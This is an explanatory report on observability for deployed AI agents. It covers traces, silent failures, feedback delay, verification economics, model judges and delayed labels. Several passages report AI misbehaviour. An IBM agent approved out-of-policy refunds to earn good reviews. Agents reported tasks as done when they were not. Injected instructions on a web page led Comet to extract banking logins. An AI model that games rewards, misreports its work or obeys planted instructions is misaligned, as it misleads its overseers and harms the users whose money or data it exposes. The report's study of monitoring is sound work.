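# Observability for deployed AI agents and the delay between an error and its detection

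## AI agents, their records, and the delay before an error is noticed

Observability is the degree to which people can reconstruct what happened inside a system from the records it produces. It matters for AI agents, which companies now use to answer customers, write software and move money, because usually nobody watches an agent while it works, and anyone who later wants to know what happened in a particular case has to look at the records. Agents also make mistakes that look exactly like finished work, and some time may pass before anyone notices them. Researchers and engineers disagree about how far better records would shorten that delay, and about whether shortening it would save much money.

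*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. It described best practices, validated methods and common terminology as still "nascent". One workshop participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". According to the report, AI systems need monitoring after release because developers test them in controlled settings that leave out much of real use, and because the same system may behave differently when it gets the same input twice.

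### One run of a refund agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, reads that text and runs any tool call it contains, such as a database query or a payment. The harness then returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

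Suppose a retailer lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that she no longer wants a kettle she bought 40 days ago for €48, which is still in its box. The agent reads the request and queries the order database to confirm the date and price. It searches the retailer's internal documents for the returns policy and gets back a page. It compares the page with the order, calls a payment tool that sends €48 to the customer's card, and writes her a polite reply. This takes about six seconds, and no employee sees it.

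What the run leaves behind is its telemetry, the records that a running system sends out: logs, metrics and traces.

A log is a list of timestamped lines, roughly one for each event. For example, one line might record that the policy search returned one document at 14:02:03, and the next that the payment tool accepted a refund of €48 at 14:02:05. A metric is a number that engineers follow over time, such as refunds per hour, the share of tool calls that fail, or the average cost of a run. In *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to run and repair agent systems, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) found four kinds of metric in common use, covering the state of the machines, application performance, cost, and document retrieval. Metrics don't record the details of individual events, such as the €48 refund, but they take little storage and engineers can easily set alarms on them.

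The kettle case requires the trace, the linked record of a single agent run. A trace consists of timed steps called spans, linked by a shared identifier. Each span is a model call, a tool call or a handover to another agent, and the customer's run might have six or seven. In ordinary software, a trace mainly shows which program called which and how long each took. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's trace must also include the input and output text of each step, because the model generates much of that text afresh on every run. In the refund run, this text includes the policy page the search returned. Standard trace formats allow one company's tools to read traces produced by another's. Practitioners who had run agents in production for months, writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), give a rule for dividing the work: "Traces are for debugging, metrics are for alerting."

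The word observability comes from control theory, where the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960. A system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs alone. Software engineers borrowed the term for distributed systems, in which one request passes through many programs on many machines. The older practice of watching preset alarms catches problems that somebody foresaw. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to a widely used open-source telemetry standard, describes the aim of observability as letting people ask new questions about a system, so that they can also handle "unknown unknowns".

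### A fault with no error message

One Monday morning, the retailer updates the search index behind the policy lookup and mistakenly includes last year's returns policy, which gave customers 60 days to return an item instead of the current 30. The agent reads the old policy, applies it as written and refunds the kettle when it should have refused.

Most of the agent's work that day is still correct. The wrong refunds are all for returns made between day 31 and day 60, because earlier returns qualify under both policies and later ones qualify under neither. Every tool call returns a success code, and the agent's replies are as polite as usual.

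This is a silent failure, meaning that the system delivers a wrong result without a technical error and so looks healthy. Wang and colleagues print the log of a loud failure in a multi-agent refund workflow, where one agent hands over a field named "reason" but the refund interface expects "refund reason code". The log shows a warning about the mismatch, and a third of a second later the interface rejects the request with an error. The customer has to wait for her money, but the retailer has an error line to search for and no wrong payment has gone out. Rao and colleagues make a similar distinction between two kinds of monitoring. Operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, and functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended. The retailer's agent would pass operational monitoring all week while failing functionality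 monitoring.

Silent failures take several forms. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a patient asks a scheduling agent to keep her appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, though every call succeeds. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes database queries that run without errors but group the figures by the wrong key or leave out a filter that the question required. The refund fault begins one step earlier, in the data a tool returns to the agent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls such a cause a silent fault, and reports finding three kinds of silent failure in 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. In its tests, 74.0% of an unguarded agent's answers were wrong. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces the damage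 to the moment the agent first receives the bad data and accepts it without noticing anything odd, before any retry or change of course. If the agent instead reports that the data is unavailable, people or programs further along can still deal with the problem.

The best count of such failures among these works covers a fault similar to the refund error, in which an agent reports a task as done when the system's state shows otherwise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, retailers and telecom companies. Such false success made up 44 to 52% of all failures where only the agent operated the system, and 3% in the one setting where a simulated customer could check the state independently. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often agents fail, and one setting is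 weak evidence that the customer's checking caused the difference. The refund error is also harder to detect than these, because the agent did pay the €48 it reported and its reply would match the payment system.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more anecdotal. *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV relaying the American broadcaster CNBC, describes a customer-service agent that IBM found approving refunds outside policy. The agent had received good reviews for doing so and had begun to pursue reviews at the expense of the rules. The report is second-hand and gives no dates or sums, but the case closely resembles the retailer's problem. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a single system in more detail, a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs that had run continuously since March 2026. It had 4,286 unit tests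 and 827 other automatic checks, but silent failures still got through. Wu considers these failures most dangerous when the language model turns an error into fluent, plausible prose and delivers it to the user.

### The clock of an error

It helps to put the refund fault on a clock. The times below are invented, like the retailer.

| Moment | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment of the change | The retailer's new search index goes live with last year's policy in it | Day 0, 09:00 |
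| First wrong output | The agent refunds the kettle | Day 0, 14:02 |
| Recording of the evidence | The trace stores the outdated page that the agent read | Day 0, 14:02 |
| Detection | A bookkeeper spots refunds on orders older than 30 days and tells the team that runs the agent | Day 11 |
| Discovery of the cause | An engineer opens several traces and finds the old page | Day 12 |
| Stop | The team switches the agent off | Day 12 |
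| Repair | The retailer has restored the right policy and dealt with the wrong refunds | Day 30 |

The order can vary. A cautious team would switch the agent off on day 11, before it knew the cause, which would prevent a day of wrong refunds but leave the retailer without the agent for that day. Repair may also be incomplete, since the retailer can hardly demand €48 back from every customer who received it in good faith.

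The longest part of the delay before anyone acts is between recording the evidence and detecting it. The proof was in storage within seconds of the payment, but nobody opened it for eleven days. This was not necessarily negligence. Practitioners at the CNCF point out that people cannot read every trace when many agents run hundreds of sessions a day, so they have software pick out unusual runs for human review, namely those that loop, cost a lot or produce tool errors. None of those tests would have caught the kettle refund, because a wrong refund takes as long and costs as much to process as a right one.

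Feedback latency is the time from a wrong output to the moment someone able to act learns that it is wrong. For the kettle refund, it is eleven days. Each wrong refund has its own latency, so one issued on day 10 has a latency of one day, even though the fault behind it is just as old. The customer may well have known on day 0 that the refund broke the 30-day rule, but that didn't end the delay, because she couldn't correct the agent. An automatic alert sent to an inbox nobody reads doesn't end it either.

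Outcome delay, by contrast, is the time until the ground truth becomes available, whether or not anyone checks it. The ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome against which people judge an output. In the kettle case it was available from the start, since anyone who compared this year's policy with the date of purchase at 14:02 would have seen the mistake. The outcome delay was therefore zero, and the retailer could in principle have avoided all eleven days.

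If the customer instead says that her parcel never arrived, and the agent refunds her on her word, whether the refund was right depends on whether the parcel turns up, at a neighbour's door or in a depot. It may take three weeks to find out, and until then even a flawless trace of the run can't show whether the refund was right. In that case the outcome delay is three weeks, and feedback can hardly come sooner unless someone experienced makes a good guess.

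Writers on the subject do not always distinguish outcome delay from feedback latency. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the main source of the economic argument for observability, defines feedback latency as "the time required for the ground truth of an outcome to reveal itself", which this report calls outcome delay. Its examples range from milliseconds for an error in compiling a program to years for a venture-capital investment. The same paragraph describes verification as the period of liability during which an error remains undetected, which is much closer to feedback latency as this report uses the term. The paper's formula for the cost to verify an agent's work uses a single symbol for both. The difference matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to buy better records, because records can help people learn of an error sooner but cannot make the outcome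 itself arrive sooner.

Engineers also use "latency" to mean software's response time, which standard monitoring tracks. This is unrelated to the other two delays. The refund agent responds in six seconds and has a feedback latency of eleven days, and a faster model would shorten only the response time.

### Where opinion divides

Catalini and colleagues argue that long feedback delays make it expensive for a firm to check an agent's output and accept responsibility for it, so firms should invest heavily in observability. A rival view is that checking is limited by whether the reviewer knows the right answer, since even a perfect record of an agent issuing a refund is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the refund was due. A third view is that firms should spend the money on prevention, because an agent acts within seconds and some of its actions are irreversible.

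These positions differ on what a running agent's records can show, how long errors now go unnoticed, when faster detection saves money, and what stops organisations from combining their records when an agent's work passes between them.

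## The case that better records make AI work cheaper to verify

The economic argument for observability starts with the cost of checking an agent's work. An agent may produce a contract, a program or a refund decision for almost nothing, but the firm that uses it still has to check it and is responsible for any errors. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of producing such work to keep falling with the price of computing. Verification depends on people, who have limited hours and need years to become expert, so its cost may fall slowly or even rise. They conclude that a shortage of people to check the work will limit how much useful work firms get from agents.

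The argument is theoretical because Catalini and colleagues derive their results from assumed relations between costs, without estimating those costs from real firms or agents. Their formulas show what would follow if verification worked as they describe, but not how large any effect would be. They list the paper as a working paper and leave the full mathematics of several extensions, including the one on liability, to a later version.

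### The price of standing behind an output

The model economy consists of a great many tasks, each with two costs. The cost to automate a task, c_A, rises with the amount of information the task involves and falls with computing power and available knowledge. The cost to verify it is:

c_H = w(S) × t_fb / S

Here w is the hourly wage of an expert who could check the work, or more strictly, what her time would earn elsewhere. S is her stock of experience, and t_fb is the feedback latency in the paper's sense, the time until the truth about the output is known.

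Experience is in the denominator because an experienced person can often tell how a slow task will end without waiting for it. But experience also raises the wage. If an expert with S = 4 earns $120 an hour, each hour of latency costs $30. If a better expert with S = 8 earns $300 an hour, each hour of latency costs $37.50. The better expert needs less time but still costs more, an effect the paper calls "verification cost disease".

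They also fear that S will shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work early in their careers, and agents are taking over much of that work. If the wage stayed the same, a fall in S from 4 to 2 would double the cost of each check.

The verification budget, B, is the most a firm will pay to verify a task, and it depends heavily on who bears the damage from a mistake. Where the law makes the firm pay for the damage, as in healthcare or finance, B is high and the firm hires experts. Where the damage is spread across people outside the firm and enforcement is weak, B may be close to zero.

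The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that an agent can do for less than human labour would cost (c_A < w) and that can be checked for less than the budget (c_H < B). The paper calls this the "Safe Industrial Zone". Its "Runaway Risk Zone" contains the tasks that agents can do cheaply but that cost too much to verify. Firms may deploy agents on these tasks anyway if they expect to lose less from failures than they would spend on checking.

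The measurability gap, Δm, is the share of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to verify. It can mislead because the two shares can cover different tasks. If agents could cheaply do one half of all tasks and people could afford to verify only the other half, the gap would be zero, yet nobody could afford to verify anything the agents did. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and say the danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They use the gap as a rough measure of that danger when automation is growing faster than affordable verification.

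### Three tasks on a $200 budget

A hypothetical firm has an expert who earns w = $120 an hour and has experience S = 4. Experience has no natural unit, so S = 4 means only that each hour of latency costs a quarter of her hourly wage. The firm will spend up to B = $200 on verifying a task. Its agents do three kinds of task, all cheap to automate and equal in weight. The firm learns after one hour whether a code change was right, after 10 hours whether a stock order was right, and after 1,000 hours (about six weeks) whether a price change was right.

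| Task | Latency | Cost to verify | Within budget? | Latency cut to a fifth | New cost | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | 1 hour | $30 | Yes | 0.2 hours | $6 | Yes |
| Stock order | 10 hours | $300 | No | 2 hours | $60 | Yes |
| Price change | 1,000 hours | $30,000 | No | 200 hours | $6,000 | No |

After the cut, the verifiable share rises from one third to two thirds, and the measurability gap falls from two thirds to one third.

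Only the stock order became affordable to verify. The code change already was, and the price change is still far over budget despite a saving of $24,000. With these numbers, the dividing line is a latency of 6 hours 40 minutes (B × S / w), so cutting latency to a fifth helps only tasks whose original latency was between that line and 33 hours 20 minutes. Better tools would help a firm with many tasks in that range a lot, but would do almost nothing for one whose tasks nearly all have very short or very long latencies. This is consistent with the paper's proof, which shows only that faster feedback cannot lower the verifiable share.

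Raising the budget to $1,000 would have had the same effect as cutting the latencies, because the budget would then cover the stock order's $300 but not the price change's $30,000. In the model, a liability law that makes firms willing to pay five times as much for checking has the same effect as tools that make feedback five times faster.

The sharp cutoff at $200 is artificial, though. A firm that learns after 200 hours that a price was wrong can correct it 33 days earlier than before. That may be worth a lot, but the verifiable share doesn't measure that benefit.

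Better records could shorten the stock order's ten-hour delay only if the supplier's rejection sits unread for part of that time, because records cannot make the supplier reply sooner.

### How records enter the formula

Catalini and colleagues describe latency as, conceptually, "the inverse of observability". They have in mind records such as audited traces, incident registries and archives of outcomes, which help people settle quickly whether something went wrong. In one version of the formula, they divide the cost to verify by a factor that grows with the stock of past cases, because each resolved case serves as a precedent for the next. With the refund agent, for example, once an engineer has traced one wrong refund to last year's returns policy, she could search the stored traces for every other run that read the same page and perhaps settle hundreds of refunds in an afternoon.

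Records can also save an expert time without giving her better evidence of whether the work was correct. A tool that condenses a long trace into the few steps that matter lets her review more runs in an hour.

The authors point to a drawback of such records. Corrections, code reviews and audit logs are good training data, so experts who check today's agents help automate more of their own field, which the authors call the "Codifier's Curse". This lowers the cost of automation and so adds to the work that someone has to verify. They therefore prefer tools that help people understand what an agent is doing over tools that only speed up feedback, which they say "would favor agentic learning too".

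### Why waiting counts as a cost

In the example, verifying one price change costs $30,000, equal to 250 hours of the expert's wages, even though experts aren't paid to wait. She might spend twenty minutes looking at the sales figures and the rest of the six weeks on other paid work.

Catalini and colleagues reply that the formula accounts for responsibility as well as inspection. Whoever signs for an output is answerable for it until it is known whether the output was right, so a venture-capital partner may need little time to review an investment but is responsible for its outcome for years.

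This answers part of the objection. An open liability costs more the longer it stays open, because a firm may have to hold reserves or turn down other risks. But there is no obvious reason for that cost to follow the expert's hourly wage. Suppose the firm sets aside $10,000 against a bad price change and pays 10% a year for its capital. Holding that reserve for 1,000 hours costs about $114. If one price change in fifty goes wrong and loses the whole $10,000, the expected loss adds $200. The total is $314, about 1% of what the formula gives. It depends mainly on the size and likelihood of the loss, and c_H includes neither.

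The formula would be about right if an expert could be answerable for only a few open outcomes at a time. With S = 4, each hour of waiting costs a quarter of her wage, as though she could be answerable for four outcomes at once and do no other paid work. That may roughly describe an investor who sits on a few company boards, but a refunds manager can be answerable for thousands of open refunds and still do her job. So the liability reading supports the claim that long delays make verification more expensive, but not the amounts the formula gives, especially for small and numerous tasks.

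The formula also treats each output separately, so it leaves out the further wrong refunds that the retailer's agent issued before anyone noticed the first.

### What firms should do

Catalini and colleagues use the model to advise companies. They say a firm should track how much of its agents' work someone has meaningfully checked and can stand behind. It should also keep a detailed log of failures, as a rough guide to the risk it has not yet seen, and shorten its feedback loops to catch problems early. The people or models that check the work should be independent of the agent that did it, since a checker built on the same model may miss the same errors.

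The advice uses the term "verifiable share" slightly differently from the model. In the model's formulas, it covers work that a firm could afford to check, but in the advice it covers work that someone has checked. The difference matters for the kettle refund, which was cheap to check and so belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, but which nobody checked for eleven days. If an employee had checked 50 of the week's 10,000 refunds, the retailer could have reported a checked share of 0.5%, and its managers would at least have known how few refunds had been checked.

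The authors also want firms to tie the scale of deployment to verification. They express the risk from unverified work as:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

L_a is the amount of work the agents do, s_v here is the verifiable share of that work, and τ measures from 0 to 1 how well the agents follow human intent. A firm that sets a ceiling on X_A can run more agents only if it verifies more of their work or aligns them better. In the three-task example, the unverified share fell from two thirds to one third, so the firm could double its agents' workload without raising the calculated risk. The calculation weights all unverified work equally, but the price change, which remains unverified in the example, might do far more damage than a faulty stock order.

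To make prices reflect the same risk, the paper recommends replacing a flat fee with a charge for each use plus a liability premium that rises with the difficulty of verifying the task. If customers won't pay enough to cover the liability on additional work, the firm should improve its verification before it expands.

### Insurance for an agent's mistakes

If a firm can price the risk of an agent's mistakes, it can also sell a guarantee against them. Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to compete less on what their agents can do and more on whether they will pay when an agent fails. They describe insurance as "an information-and-control business". The company that runs an agent sees its traces, its near misses and the share of its work that someone has checked, so it can adjust the premium to the agent's current behaviour and step in when that behaviour worsens. A traditional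 insurer has capital and experience with claims, but without telemetry it has to rely on past losses, which may come from an earlier version of the agent. Catalini and colleagues expect platforms either to insure their own agents or to form close partnerships with insurers.

They accept that private insurance has limits, because many agents run on the same few models and may fail at the same time. They also doubt that private capital could cover the wider effects of near-AGI systems. They think regulators must first require standard incident reports and auditable traces, because insurers cannot price rare disasters without these records.

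They cite the voice-software company ElevenLabs, which launched insured voice agents in February 2026, as evidence that this market is already forming. The policy depends on a certificate called AIUC-1 from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, as Fortune (2025) reported in July. According to ElevenLabs, AIUC developed the standard with researchers from MIT, MITRE and Stanford. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* attributes the claim that these were the first insured voice agents to ElevenLabs itself.

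The case supports the prediction that insurers will cover agents, but it provides little evidence about real-time observability. According to ElevenLabs' announcement, the cover is based on 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios modelled on documented failures such as hallucinations and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent). These tests gave the insurers the risk profile they needed. ElevenLabs also applies automatic evaluation criteria to all live calls, but the announcement does not link the premium or the cover to those results. Catalini and colleagues treat the certificate as evidence of a verifiable share. That is generous, because a simulated attack shows how an agent behaved in a test, not how much of its later work anyone could check.

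ElevenLabs reports that one customer obtained certification in four weeks for an agent that answers questions about property. It does not report premiums, coverage limits or claims paid. The insurance argument would be much stronger if an insurer adjusted a policy's price according to the agent's live record, and several years of claims showed that the price had been about right.

### The precedent of computer security

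In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue for monitoring without relying on the formula. As companies moved their operations online, they had to detect intrusions in a growing volume of network traffic. Over decades they built shared tools and standards, and learned what to log and which threats to look for. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that agents are spreading too fast for companies to take that long again. By their figures, the share of agents' tools that take actions such as editing files, running code or making payments rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

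They also point to failures that prerelease testing missed. A hidden instruction on a web page led Perplexity's Comet agent to visit a user's banking site and extract login details. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker obtain sensitive files by sending an email, without the user clicking on anything. If tests at large companies miss such weaknesses, agents also have to be monitored while in use.

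They take two ways of keeping the work manageable from computer security. One is sampling. The network protocol NetFlow, for example, might log one packet of data in every thousand. The other is to match monitoring to risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications for compliance is monitored far more closely than one that summarises meetings. They say companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets.

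Matching monitoring to risk suits a firm's agents better than sampling does. Sampling shows the general pattern of traffic well but can miss rare errors. If the outdated returns policy had led to 300 wrong refunds and the retailer had kept one trace in a thousand, it would have had only about a one-in-four chance of keeping a trace of any of them. Security monitoring also looks for intruders, who often leave recognisable patterns, whereas the refund agent was doing its normal job.

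The advice to concentrate on high-risk agents differs from what the three-task example suggests. In the model, tools pay off most on tasks just over the budget, and money spent on making the price change easier to verify is wasted until the cost of verifying it falls below $200. Srikumar and Nguyen would monitor a dangerous task heavily even if it could not be fully verified. That seems the better rule for a company that wants to limit damage, because catching some serious errors is useful even when it can't catch them all.

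Srikumar and Nguyen disagree with people who would restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They agree that restrictions matter, but argue that restrictions work only against failures that somebody predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. They also claim that monitoring built after a breach always costs more than monitoring built in advance, but they give no figures, and this probably isn't true of every small deployment.

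### Responses to the economic paper

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the paper sympathetically in his newsletter, *Import AI 447*, and then asked whether it was "theory slop". Some passages struck him as AI-generated, especially the economic theory, which seemed to him more for show than to support the argument, though he admitted that there was no way to know. The paper's acknowledgements thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with the manuscript. None of this shows that the formula is wrong, and Clark still took seriously the paper's main conclusion that people must build the means to verify agents' work if they are to benefit from it.

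The blog post *Theory Slop*, whose author is not an economist and wrote it with AI assistance, made two substantive objections. The first is that lawyers, doctors and engineers already sign for their work and can lose their licences over it, so deploying unverified agents would be irrational for them. Catalini and colleagues' model can accommodate this, because licensing is one reason for a high verification budget, and the risk the model describes lies mainly in work where nobody's licence is at stake. The second objection is that an AI as capable as the paper imagines could check its own output, which would remove the human bottleneck. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to try this and warn that an AI may miss the same errors twice. Their argument therefore depends on how independent an AI checker can be, which the model assumes without establishing.

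*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a separate theoretical paper on how organisations adopt agents, also treats the cost of verification as a limit, and it distinguishes between reasons for that cost. If verification is expensive only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, better tools should make it cheaper. Checking refunds against the current returns policy is an example. Other work requires professional judgment or knowledge of the context, and a customer without that expertise may be unable to tell whether the work was correct even after using it.

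## The case that the limit is knowing the right answer

Telemetry records what an agent did, but to verify the work, someone must also know what the agent should have done. On this view, firms mostly lack that knowledge, and better records do little to supply it.

Suppose a bank lets an agent approve small loans. The agent reads an applicant's payslips, checks her credit history and lends her €20,000 over five years. The trace contains every document and every step, and an auditor can review the whole run in a few minutes, but he still doesn't know whether she will repay. If she stops paying in the eighteenth month, the bank learns of it then, as it would have without the trace.

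According to this argument, a person could read a complete trace the moment a run ends and still miss an error because they don't know the right answer. The argument also applies to work whose outcome never becomes clear. An agent's legal memo may cite real cases but misjudge how a court would apply them, and if the dispute never reaches court, nobody finds out. A reviewer who couldn't have written the memo can't tell whether its analysis is right by reading the list of documents the agent opened.

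### Two delays in one symbol

In the cost-to-verify formula of Catalini and colleagues, t_fb covers both the outcome delay and the delay in noticing. Better records shorten only the delay in noticing. The invented figures below show what happens if perfect monitoring cuts that delay to zero.

| Output | Outcome delay | Delay in noticing | Total | Total with perfect monitoring | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
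| Code that fails an automatic test | 30 seconds | 2 days | 2 days | 30 seconds | Over 99% |
| Card payment that proves fraudulent | 21 days | 3 days | 24 days | 21 days | 12.5% |
| Loan that defaults | 18 months | 1 month | 19 months | 18 months | About 5% |

A firm that buys monitoring tools for its software team may therefore get nearly all the benefit the formula predicts, while a bank that buys them for its loan agent gets very little. The formula doesn't reflect this difference because it counts an hour of waiting for the borrower the same as an hour in an unread inbox.

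A good reply is that a bank can judge whether the agent decided properly without waiting for a default. Banks lend at a known risk, and if two in every hundred sound loans default, a single default doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. An auditor can check on the same day whether the agent confirmed the applicant's income and kept to the bank's lending limits, but needs the trace to do so. This only works while the bank's rules still pick out people who repay, and the bank finds that out from repayments.

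The argument has least force where the right answer is already written down somewhere, as it was for the kettle refund.

### Labels that arrive late or never

Machine-learning researchers met this problem long before AI agents, in systems that score credit or flag fraud. They call the correct answer for a case its label. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) uses the term verification latency for the time until the label arrives, which is infinite if it never does. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) calls the same quantity label latency and defines it as the label's arrival time minus the case's. This latency is close to outcome delay, but a label can also be late because nobody has recorded an outcome that has already happened.

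Lending produces both late and missing labels. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that a lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepted. If the loan agent rejects people who would have repaid, the lender will never have repayment records that reveal the mistake. It could report excellent accuracy on its accepted loans while turning away hundreds of creditworthy applicants.

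Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they didn't make, and months or years for some clinical predictions. Because regulated institutions also validate software changes slowly, Solozobov writes, six months or more can pass between detecting a possible problem and confirming it.

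Generative systems have the same difficulty. Rao and colleagues list the lack of good ground-truth data as a barrier to checking whether a deployed system still works as intended. They quote *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), which describes ground-truth labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

### Estimating accuracy before the labels arrive

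Engineers can't wait for the right answers, so they look for signs that accuracy has fallen. The most common method compares new inputs with old ones. If this month's loan applications differ markedly from the ones developers used to test the model, software raises an alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, notes that this method needs no labels but that the shifts it detects may not affect performance. A bank that opens a branch near a university will receive different applications, and its agent may handle them well.

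The reverse failure, in which accuracy falls while the inputs look the same, is more dangerous. Suppose interest rates rise and borrowers with ordinary incomes begin to default more often. Their applications look the same as they did last year, but the right decision on some of them has changed. Researchers call this concept drift.

Solozobov tested several warning signs on about 590,000 card transactions. He introduced changes himself and hid the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. Together, the signs detected every change that shifted the inputs, but missed changes that affected only the relationship between inputs and fraud. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and the changes were artificial, so the perfect detection rate may not carry over to real data. The failure probably will, because fraudsters try to cause this kind of change by making stolen-card payments look ordinary.

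Another method relies on the model's confidence. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 98% chance of repaying, the bank can estimate that about 20 will default without waiting to see who does. This works only while the model is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the borrowers it rates at 98% do repay. If a recession raised the true default rate to 6%, about 60 borrowers would default, but the estimate would stay at 20. Solozobov observes that such estimates typically overstate performance after concept drift, when accuracy matters most.

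Prati and de Faria use confidence more cautiously, as a stopgap. Their method counts each unlabelled case according to the model's calibrated probabilities, then replaces that count with the real label when it arrives. On some real data, this recovered the model's recall (the share of true cases, such as actual frauds, that it finds) but only partly corrected the estimate of its precision (the share of its alarms that are right). Any error in the model's calibration carries into the estimates.

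*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that uses disagreement between models to raise an alarm and is designed to ignore harmless changes. The method guarantees few false alarms and reliable detection only under stated assumptions about the data, and its detection rates varied noticeably from run to run.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels unless it assumes something about how the data has changed. For example, the bank's agent could receive identical applications and make identical decisions in two possible years, one in which 2% of the approved borrowers default and one in which 6% do. A monitor that uses only applications and decisions must give the same estimate for both years, so it is wrong about at least one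 of them. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, because it describes the new inputs more precisely but can't show how the right answers changed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related task, in which a model gives a set of possible answers that should include the right one.

This proof covers only possibilities that leave identical records, so observability can still help when the records differ. An agent's trace often contains far more than the inputs to a credit model. In the refund case, the trace contained last year's returns policy, so a monitor with a copy of the current policy could have distinguished right refunds from wrong ones. Richer records can reveal some hidden changes, but a record made on the day of a loan cannot contain the next year's unemployment rate.

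### Asking another model

A model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can avoid the wait for an outcome. It can grade a legal memo a second after the agent finishes, based on what it has learned about good legal memos. For work that takes professional judgment, this resembles asking an expert for an opinion, and it is cheap enough for a firm to do with every output. For a loan decision, though, a judge can only produce another forecast of whether the borrower will repay.

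The main worry, which Catalini and colleagues raise about AI checkers in general, is that the judge misses the same errors as the agent. Suppose an agent produces 5,000 wrong outputs and a firm runs two judges over them, each of which misses 20% of errors. About 200 errors get past both judges if their misses are independent, but 1,000 do if they miss the same errors. Testing each judge separately would show an 80% catch rate in either case, so the firm wouldn't know whether the judges' misses overlapped.

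*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives a small piece of evidence on this from Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. In 400 spreadsheet tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 edited a workbook and ordinary software recalculated every formula. A small, specially trained model then compared the results with the user's request. This check turned 6 failed tasks into successes, compared with 2 when Claude did the checking itself.

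Dastidar calls this result preliminary, and it comes from a company testing its own product. It also rests on very small numbers, six and two. The small checker wasn't fully independent, because the company had trained it partly on explanations written by Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose work it checked. Its specialised training might explain the difference just as well as its independence does.

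Dastidar also found that the checker flagged only about a fifth of the failed tasks, even when it had the recalculated figures. He argues that the source of truth behind a check limits what it can catch. Recalculation shows what a formula produces, but not whether the user wanted that formula. In another of his tests, the agent had to reject questions built on invented methods, and the only source of truth was a model's own re-evaluation of the claims.

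Studies of scientific peer review compare AI reviewers with human experts more thoroughly, though reviewing a paper differs from grading an agent's finished task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Panels of three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that the human panel commented on, but made only 46.3% of the same specific criticisms.

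The same study measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. The overlap was 3.4% between two humans, 5.1% between a human and an AI reviewer, and 20.9% between two AI reviewers. Adding a second AI reviewer to the first therefore helps less than adding a human would. This is evidence that the models' attention is correlated, and probably their omissions too, although the study counted shared criticisms, not shared mistakes. The 3.4% figure also shows why agreement with an expert is a difficult test of a judge, since experts reading the same paper rarely pick out the same faults.

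*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed participants in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Nearly half (49.4%) thought the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. These are opinions, and some came from authors whose own papers were under review, but they are consistent with AI reviews being a useful addition to human reviews and a poor substitute for them.

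### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A firm can live with a biased judge if it measures the bias. Statisticians call one way of doing this prediction-powered inference. The judge grades everything, people grade a small random sample, and the firm uses the difference between them on that sample to correct the judge's overall figure:

corrected error rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

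Suppose a judge marks 3% of 100,000 outputs as wrong. In a random sample of 1,000 of those outputs, people find 5% wrong, while the judge marks 3.2% as wrong. The judge's rate is therefore 1.8 points too low, and the corrected rate for all 100,000 is 3% + 1.8% = 4.8%. The firm should expect about 4,800 wrong outputs instead of 3,000.

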